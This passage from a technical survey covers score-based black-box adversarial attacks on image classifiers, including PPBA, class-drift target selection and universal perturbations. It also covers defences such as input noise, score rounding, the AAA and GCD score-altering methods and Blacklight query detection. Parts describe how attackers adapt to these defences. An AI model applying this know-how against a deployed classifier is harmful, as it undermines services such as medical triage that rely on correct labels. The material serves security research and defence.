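An attacker without a surrogate can still use the results of earlier steps to adapt the search to the image. SimBA keeps only the current score and perturbation, so it has no record of which changes failed. Li, Ji and colleagues proposed PPBA in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*. PPBA uses both successes and failures to choose the next step.

PPBA searches among 1,500 to 4,000 low-frequency cosine waves, depending on the network. In each iteration, it chooses a change of −ρ, 0 or +ρ for each wave, with ρ = 0.01, and tests the combined change with one query. It keeps the change if the margin loss falls.

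For each wave, PPBA counts how often the loss fell and how often it didn't with each of the three choices, −ρ, 0 and +ρ. All counts start at 1, so the choices are equally likely at first. Suppose one wave's counts are now three successes and one failure for −ρ, one of each for 0, and one success and three failures for +ρ. The success rates are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Dividing each by their sum of 1.5 gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 for the next draw.

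These counts are noisy because a good choice for one wave can appear in a bad overall combination. But over many queries, the attack becomes more likely to make choices that tend to help. The approach assumes that the useful direction for a wave stays roughly the same as the image changes.

A PPBA step is not much longer than a SimBA step. With 1,500 waves, about 1,000 change in the first iteration, so the step has a length of 0.01 × √1,000, or 0.32. But PPBA changes the same waves repeatedly, so SimBA's square-root bound doesn't apply. Li and colleagues prove only that the norm after T iterations is at most ρT√m, where m is the number of waves. With 1,500 waves, this bound exceeds 5 after 13 iterations, so they also project the perturbation back within a set limit.

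They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with an L2 limit of 5 and only 2,000 queries per image. PRBA in the table is the same attack with equal probabilities throughout. Each failure counts as 2,000 queries in the averages.

| Network | SimBA-DCT | PRBA | PPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.0%, 779 queries | 82.9%, 790 queries | 84.8%, 668 queries |
| VGG-16 | 88.5%, 722 queries | 88.5%, 663 queries | 90.3%, 548 queries |
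| Inception v3 | 61.2%, 1,181 queries | 62.1%, 1,118 queries | 65.3%, 1,051 queries |

PPBA used 11% to 24% fewer queries than SimBA-DCT, but it succeeded slightly less often on ResNet-50. PRBA's average query counts were close to SimBA-DCT's, so changing many waves at once explains little of the saving. Learning the probabilities reduced PRBA's average by 15% on ResNet-50, 17% on VGG-16 and 6% on Inception v3.

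SimBA-DCT's success rate of 87.0% on ResNet-50 is close to the 87.3% that Andriushchenko and colleagues measured with 10,000 queries. The images differed, but the similar rates support the earlier estimate that SimBA usually reaches a norm limit of 5 long before it runs out of queries.

PPBA had a larger advantage over SimBA-DCT on ResNet-50 under an L∞ limit of 0.05. Its success rate was 96.6% with an average of 481 queries, compared with 88.4% and 797 queries for SimBA-DCT.

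Li and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision with 50 images, aiming to remove the original top three labels, as Guo and colleagues had. PPBA succeeded on 84% of images, with an average of 314 queries per success. SimBA had succeeded on about 70% within 5,000 queries, but the two rates are not a direct comparison of the algorithms because the service may have changed in between, and PPBA used a larger ρ of 0.1 and an L∞ limit of 16/255.

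### Raising the leading wrong class

SimBA's untargeted objective is to lower the true class's probability, but this doesn't always bring the image closer to a wrong label, and better directions don't solve that problem. Suppose "panda" has a probability of 0.50 and the runner-up has 0.30. A step lowers these to 0.48 and 0.25 and spreads the remaining probability over hundreds of other classes. SimBA keeps the step because the probability of "panda" fell, even though its lead over the runner-up grew from 0.20 to 0.23.

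Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, call this problem class drift. Their method, OTS, begins with an ordinary untargeted attack, soon selects the wrong class with the highest score, and never changes that choice. From then on, SimBA keeps a step only if it raises that class's score. The attack still succeeds if the classifier returns another wrong class.

They tested SimBA on 100 ImageNet images with one random seed, cosine patterns on 8 by 8 blocks, and an L∞ limit of 8/255. Each attack ran for up to 10,000 iterations, or roughly 14,000 to 15,000 queries. The "oracle" attack in the table targets the wrong class that an earlier untargeted run with the same seed reached. A real attacker would not know this class in advance.

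| Network | Untargeted SimBA | SimBA with OTS | Oracle target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77% | 78% | 78% |
| ResNet-18 | 85% | 90% | 93% |
| VGG-16 | 84% | 85% | 89% |
| ResNet-50 | 43% | 70% | 70% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46% | 52% | 51% |

The increase on ResNet-50 is probably too large to be due to chance. On ViT-B/16, it is only six images, so the true benefit could be close to zero. Tariolle and Yger repeated the ResNet-50 test with five seeds and found a statistically significant benefit each time. These repeats rule out a lucky order of directions as the explanation, but they don't show how much the benefit varies across other image samples and architectures.

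OTS saves fewer iterations than one might expect from the success rates. Across all five networks, it reduced SimBA's average by only 4.8%, from 5,426 to 5,164 iterations, counting each failed attack at the iteration cap. Many of the additional successes probably came late in the attack.

The choice of target class matters a lot. With a random wrong class as the target, SimBA succeeded on only 14% of images on ResNet-50, far below the untargeted attack. Switching after anywhere from 5 to 500 iterations gave statistically indistinguishable results.

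SimBA may not need the initial untargeted phase. In every run that Tariolle and Yger examined, OTS chose the class that ranked second on the clean image. In a separate test, targeting that class from the start succeeded on 79% of images, compared with 80% for OTS. Both figures are higher than the 70% in the table, probably because this test allowed more iterations. An attacker can read the second-ranked class from the first query, so the simpler version needs no extra queries.

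### What the alignment measurements add

Tariolle and Yger also measured the cosine between each attack's perturbation and the oracle attack's on the same image. On ResNet-50, within 500 iterations, the cosine averaged 0.174 (an angle of about 80 degrees) for untargeted SimBA and 0.865 (about 30 degrees) for OTS. OTS switched to its targeted phase after 7.3 iterations on average, so that phase produced nearly all of the perturbation.

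This confirms that the switch changes the path of the attack, but the setup of the comparison partly explains the high cosine. The oracle attack is also targeted, and if it uses the same seed and class as OTS, the two will accept many of the same steps. The higher success rate on ResNet-50 is better evidence that the new path is useful.

OTS partly imitates the margin loss, but it chooses the competing class once instead of updating it at every query. In a test with Square Attack on ResNet-50, OTS raised the success rate from 85.0% to 98.0% when the attack used only the true-class score. With the margin loss, the success rate was 98.7% with or without OTS.

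SimBA could probably get much of the same benefit by using the margin loss directly. Tariolle and Yger argue that OTS has an advantage because the margin loss requires logits. But if the target returns unrounded probabilities, the attacker can calculate the margin exactly, since

log p(y) − log p(k) = logit of y − logit of k

for any wrong class k. With probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30, for example, the margin is log(0.50/0.30), or about 0.51. Their SimBA experiments did not include this alternative, so they show that the original objective is poor, not that OTS is the best replacement. Tashiro and colleagues did use the margin loss for their untargeted SimBA-DCT baseline, which averaged 909 queries with no failures. Guo and colleagues had reported 1,283 queries and 97.8% success with the true-class score. The image samples differed, but the direction of the change is what one would expect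 from a better objective.

OTS gave no measurable benefit on two adversarially trained networks. SimBA succeeded on 22% to 28% of images whether it was untargeted, used OTS or had the oracle's target. Tariolle and Yger suggest that most images on these networks are either easy to fool within 100 iterations or impossible to fool within the limits, which would leave few where a better objective could help. The test used only 50 images, each worth two percentage points, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

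### One perturbation for many images

All of these variants compute a new perturbation for each image. Koga and Takemoto extended SimBA to universal attacks, in which a single perturbation is meant to fool a classifier on many images, and applied it to medical image classifiers. The attacker tests each step on a whole set of images and keeps it if the combined score improves. The search needs many queries, because one trial on 1,000 images takes 1,000. After the search, the attacker can add the perturbation to new images without further queries, though it will not fool the classifier on all of them.

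## Noisy scores, rounded scores and monitored queries

SimBA and its variants decide whether to keep a step by comparing two nearly equal scores. If an untargeted attack lowers the true-class score by 0.5 over 250 to 500 accepted steps, each step lowers it by only 0.001 to 0.002 on average. The operator of a classifier can therefore disrupt the attack by making the scores slightly inaccurate, often with little effect on the labels. The operator can also leave the scores unchanged and check incoming images for signs of an attack.

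### How noise reverses a comparison

Suppose every returned score carries independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of σ√2. If a step really lowers the score by Δ, the attacker sees a rise instead with probability

Φ(−Δ/(σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this to a step with Δ = 0.002. It assumes that one sign of each vector lowers the score by Δ and the other raises it by Δ, and that the attacker queries the current image again before every comparison. The figures are an illustration, not measurements.

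| Noise σ | Comparisons misread | Vectors with a helpful step accepted | Vectors with a harmful step accepted | Progress compared with no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8% | 89% | 4% | 84% |
| 0.002 | 24% | 67% | 15% | 52% |
| 0.01 | 44% | 43% | 32% | 11% |

Harmful steps lengthen the perturbation as much as helpful ones do. With σ = 0.01, the attack needs about 6.7 times as many accepted steps for the same fall in score, which makes the perturbation about 2.6 times as long.

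### One low reading can stall the search

The original algorithm does worse than the table suggests because it compares each trial with the stored score from the last accepted query instead of querying the current image again. If noise lowered that stored score, later steps have to beat a value below the image's true score.

For example, if the true score is 0.80 and σ is 0.01, about one reading in 160 is 0.775 or lower. SimBA accepts the step that produced such a reading, even if the step didn't lower the true score. A later step that lowers the true score to 0.798 is then accepted only if its own reading is below 0.775, which happens about 1% of the time. If SimBA compared it with a fresh reading of the current image instead, it would accept the step 56% of the time. Each accepted step lowers the stored score further, so the search gets slower.

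### Rounded scores

Rounding hides small changes without adding randomness. If a service rounds its scores to two decimals, a drop of 0.002 from a random starting point changes the reported score only 20% of the time, and a drop of 0.001 only 10% of the time. SimBA rejects a step when the reported score stays the same.

Rounding makes progress harder after the first accepted step. Suppose the true score is 0.846, which the service reports as 0.85. A step to 0.844 changes the reported score to 0.84, so SimBA keeps it. The reported score will not change again until the true score drops below 0.835, so SimBA now needs a single step that lowers the true score by more than 0.009. It will reject almost every vector from then on.

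Longer steps would make the score changes easier to detect but would soon use up the norm limit. In the linear approximation, a step of size 2 instead of 0.2 lowers the score by about 0.02, but an L2 limit of 5 allows only six such steps. Better directions help more, as in SimBA-ODS, which takes its directions from a surrogate model and needed only about 49 steps in its untargeted tests, an average drop of roughly 0.01 per step.

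Targeted attacks are even harder to start. If the target class begins with a probability of 0.0001, the service reports 0.00 until the true value reaches 0.005, fifty times as high.

These are calculations, and Guo and colleagues did not test rounded scores. Their Google Cloud Vision example displays whole percentages, but the service may have returned more digits, so SimBA's success there is not evidence that it tolerates rounding. For ordinary users, rounding to two decimals changes each score by at most 0.005 and need not change the label.

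### Random noise in the image

An operator can also add noise to the image before classifying it. In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) did this with one line of code that adds new Gaussian noise to every query.

The linear approximation shows why very little noise is enough. If the noise in each pixel value has standard deviation ν, it changes the score by a typical amount of ν‖g‖, where g is the gradient. A pixel step typically changes the score by ε‖g‖/√D, where D is the number of values in the image. The ratio of the step's effect to the noise is therefore

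ε/(ν√D)

With ε = 0.2, ν = 0.01 and a 224 by 224 colour image, the ratio is 0.052. The attacker then misreads about 49% of comparisons, which is barely better than guessing, even though the noise has a standard deviation of only 2.6 brightness levels.

Byun and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 250 ImageNet images, with an L2 limit of 5 and up to 20,000 queries per image. The table gives success rates, with the average norm of the last queried perturbation in brackets.

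| Input noise ν | Clean accuracy | Pixel SimBA | SimBA-DCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.13% | 74.4% (4.02) | 95.2% (3.14) |
| 0.001 | 76.10% | 50.4% (2.43) | 68.4% (2.58) |
| 0.01 | 75.47% | 10.0% (0.57) | 10.4% (0.60) |

The norms suggest that the search stalled. Between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, pixel SimBA's average norm rose only from 0.52 to 0.57. If the step size was the usual 0.2, that is about one more step, for a total of about eight. A stored score that is too low would produce this pattern, though the experiment did not isolate the cause. Some of the remaining successes may also be due to the noise, which can briefly change the label of an image near the decision boundary.

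Noise of 0.001 mainly slowed the attack. Pixel SimBA's success rate rose from 27.2% at 5,000 queries to 50.4% at 20,000, so more queries might have overcome much of the protection.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tested the same idea against stronger attackers. They tuned each attack's step size and let the attack average up to ten queries per score, then reported the most successful version. They also fine-tuned the networks on noisy images so that they could use more noise with a similar loss of accuracy. The success rates below are for SimBA with up to 10,000 queries, under L2 limits of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet.

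| Dataset | Defence | Clean accuracy | SimBA success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 96.60% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise of 0.02 | 93.60% | 45.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning and noise of 0.05 | 92.40% | 13.7% |
| ImageNet | None | 74.90% | 71.9% |
| ImageNet | Noise of 0.02 | 73.00% | 38.8% |
| ImageNet | Fine-tuning and noise of 0.05 | 71.15% | 23.8% |

On ImageNet, SimBA succeeded almost four times as often here as in the test by Byun and colleagues, even though the noise was twice as strong. Both teams attacked a ResNet-50 under the same L2 limit, and their success rates without a defence were similar. The tuning is therefore the most likely reason for the difference, and small noise probably protects a network less well against an attacker who expects it than the 10% success rate suggests.

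Qin and colleagues also proved an upper bound on how often noise can mislead a search such as SimBA. The probability of misreading a step is at most 2Lν√D/|h|, where h is the true change in the objective and L is the fastest rate at which the objective can change. Since |h| cannot exceed Lε, the bound is at least 2ν√D/ε. For an ImageNet image with ν = 0.02 and ε = 0.2, that is 78, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The formula is still consistent with the experiments, in which noise matters more when it is large relative to the attacker's step.

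### Averaging repeated queries

An attacker who queries the same image M times and averages the scores reduces random noise by a factor of √M. Qin and colleagues measured the benefit of averaging for SimBA with input noise of 0.02 and a fixed budget of 10,000 queries.

| Queries averaged per score | SimBA success, CIFAR-10 | SimBA success, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 53.3% | 12.2% |
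| 10 | 60.4% | 13.1% |

The difference between the datasets fits the formula for input noise. With ε = 0.2, averaging ten queries lowers the misreading rate from about 45% to 34% on a CIFAR-10 image, but only from 49% to 48% on a 224 by 224 image. The larger image has 49 times as many values, so a single pixel step has much less effect relative to the noise. Byun and colleagues also found that averaging ten queries on ImageNet raised SimBA-DCT's success rate only from 10.4% to 11.2%, even though they allowed ten times as many queries.

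They also argue that averaging can fail because the average score of many noisy images may differ from the clean image's score. Their example is the function F(x) = x·x, the sum of the squared values. Noise raises its average by Dν², or about 15 for a 224 by 224 colour image with ν = 0.01. But the increase is the same for every image, so it cancels when SimBA subtracts one average from another. It may not cancel completely in a real network, but the example makes the problem look larger than it is for SimBA.

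Noise also offers less protection when the attacker has good directions from a surrogate. Byun and colleagues found that Subspace Attack, which uses surrogate gradients to guide its queries, still succeeded on 61.2% of images with noise of 0.01 under an L∞ limit. They did not test SimBA's surrogate-based variants, but noise should also offer less protection against those, because steeper directions change the score more at each step.

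### Scores altered to mislead the attacker

An operator can change the scores so that an attack's progress looks like failure, instead of adding noise. AAA, a defence proposed in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022), does this after the network has classified the image. It divides the margin loss into intervals and reverses the direction of the loss within each one.

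With an interval from 0 to 6, for example, the simplest version turns a margin of 5 into 1 and a margin of 4 into 2. A step that lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 therefore appears to raise it from 1 to 2, and an attack that minimises the margin rejects the step. SimBA then tries the same step with the opposite sign, which raises the true margin but lowers the reported one. The attack moves away from the decision boundary until it reaches the top of the interval, where another small step makes the reported margin jump from about 0 to about 12.

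AAA also adjusts the scores to improve calibration, so that predictions made with 80% confidence, for example, are correct closer to 80% of the time. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The last column gives the accuracy after 2,500 SimBA queries per image, with L∞ limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Defence | Clean accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy under SimBA |
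|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 94.78% | 3.52 | 3.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random input noise | 91.05% | 6.32 | 64.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | AAA | 94.84% | 2.46 | 83.36% |
| ImageNet | None | 77.11% | 5.42 | 20.90% |
| ImageNet | Random input noise | 75.32% | 5.79 | 63.27% |
| ImageNet | AAA | 77.17% | 4.30 | 67.14% |

AAA clearly beats noise on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, its accuracy under attack is about 4 percentage points higher, and nearly half of that gap arises because noise lowers accuracy on clean images.

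A low average calibration error does not mean that every score is reliable. Without the calibration adjustment, AAA would turn a margin of 0.1 into 5.9. With two classes, that raises the reported confidence from 52% to 99.7% on an image that the network can barely classify. The adjustment reduces such errors, but a user comparing two images could still get the wrong answer about which classification is less certain.

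An attacker who knows about the reversal can also exploit it. Chen and colleagues changed Square Attack to search in the opposite direction, and accuracy with the simple version of AAA fell from 81.36% to 57.31% after 100 queries. A smoother version based on a sine wave kept accuracy at 76.41%. Chen and colleagues argue that real attackers would struggle to tell which defence they face, but secrecy is weak protection once a defence is published and widely used.

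The sine version later proved weaker than that test suggested. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) tested it on ViT-B/16 with an adapted attack called Pendulum. Pendulum succeeded on 40.5% of images, compared with 10.9% for ordinary Square Attack under an L2 limit and 26.7% under an L∞ limit. *Dashed Line Defense*, also proposed in 2026, is designed to counter adapted attacks that use scores.

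Javeri and colleagues proposed a defence, GCD, which uses the network's gradients to choose misleading scores. It always returns the same scores for the same image, so averaging repeated queries does not help an attacker. They did not test SimBA. The table shows the success rate of Square Attack on CIFAR-10 with an L2 limit and 1,000 queries. The last column shows the sum of the changes to all the class probabilities, measured on ImageNet.

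| Defence | Square Attack success | Clean accuracy lost | Average change to scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | – | – |
| Input noise | 24.9% | 1.0 point | 0.11 |
| Noise in the logits | 21.0% | 0.6 points | 0.26 |
| Random scaling of the logits | 12.8% | 0 | 0.33 |
| AAA, sine version | 9.8% | 0.1 points | 0.28 |
| GCD | 4.2% | 0 | 0.58 |

GCD gives the best protection in this test without reducing accuracy, but it distorts the scores most. On an average image, the scores change by a total of 0.58, which means that 0.29 of the probability moves from some classes to others. This would matter to a hospital that uses the scores to send every uncertain scan to a doctor, though it may not matter to a user who reads only the label.

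The explanation for GCD's success is also incomplete. Javeri and colleagues proved that, for very small steps, the attacker misreads at least θ/180 of random directions, where θ is the angle in degrees between the true gradient and the one the scores imply. On CIFAR-10 the angle averaged about 25 to 28 degrees, which puts this minimum at about 15%. By the earlier calculation, a search like SimBA would keep about 70% of its normal progress at that error rate. The angle alone therefore cannot explain why Square Attack's success rate fell from 87.8% to 4.2%.

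### Detecting near-duplicate queries

SimBA's queries are easy to recognise as a group because they are all close to one original image. In pixel SimBA, consecutive queries differ in at most two values, and nearly all of the image still matches the original after hundreds of accepted steps. SimBA-DCT changes more values at each step, but changes each one only very slightly.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) introduces a detector for such near-duplicates. It computes a fingerprint for each image, which is a small set of hashes from different parts of the image's data. A hash is a short code that looks unrelated to its input but is always the same for the same input. Two nearly identical images share most of their hashes, so Blacklight flags a query if its fingerprint overlaps enough with that of any earlier query. It compares queries from all accounts, so switching accounts doesn't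 help an attacker.

Li and colleagues tested two versions of NES, the boundary attack, HopSkipJump and ECO, which searches without estimating gradients. Blacklight detected most of them after 2 to 6 queries and the boundary attack after fewer than 40 on average. It flagged more than 90% of the queries in every attack except the boundary attack, while an earlier detector flagged less than 2%. No attack succeeded when Blacklight rejected every flagged query, but 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded with the earlier detector.

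Li and colleagues did not test SimBA, so these rates are only indirect evidence about it. SimBA would probably be at least as easy to detect as NES, because its consecutive queries are more alike. If Blacklight caught it after six queries and rejected the rest, SimBA could have accepted at most five steps. The resulting perturbation would have a norm of at most 0.45, far less than its attacks on ResNet-50 usually needed.

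Detection leaves the scores and labels of accepted queries unchanged, but it can reject legitimate queries. Li and colleagues found that ordinary users rarely send such similar images, though this depends on the service. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of security camera stills, which a similarity detector might flag as an attack. It also reports that some label-only attacks have evaded Blacklight, so the detection rates from 2020 may not hold against attackers who know how the detector works.
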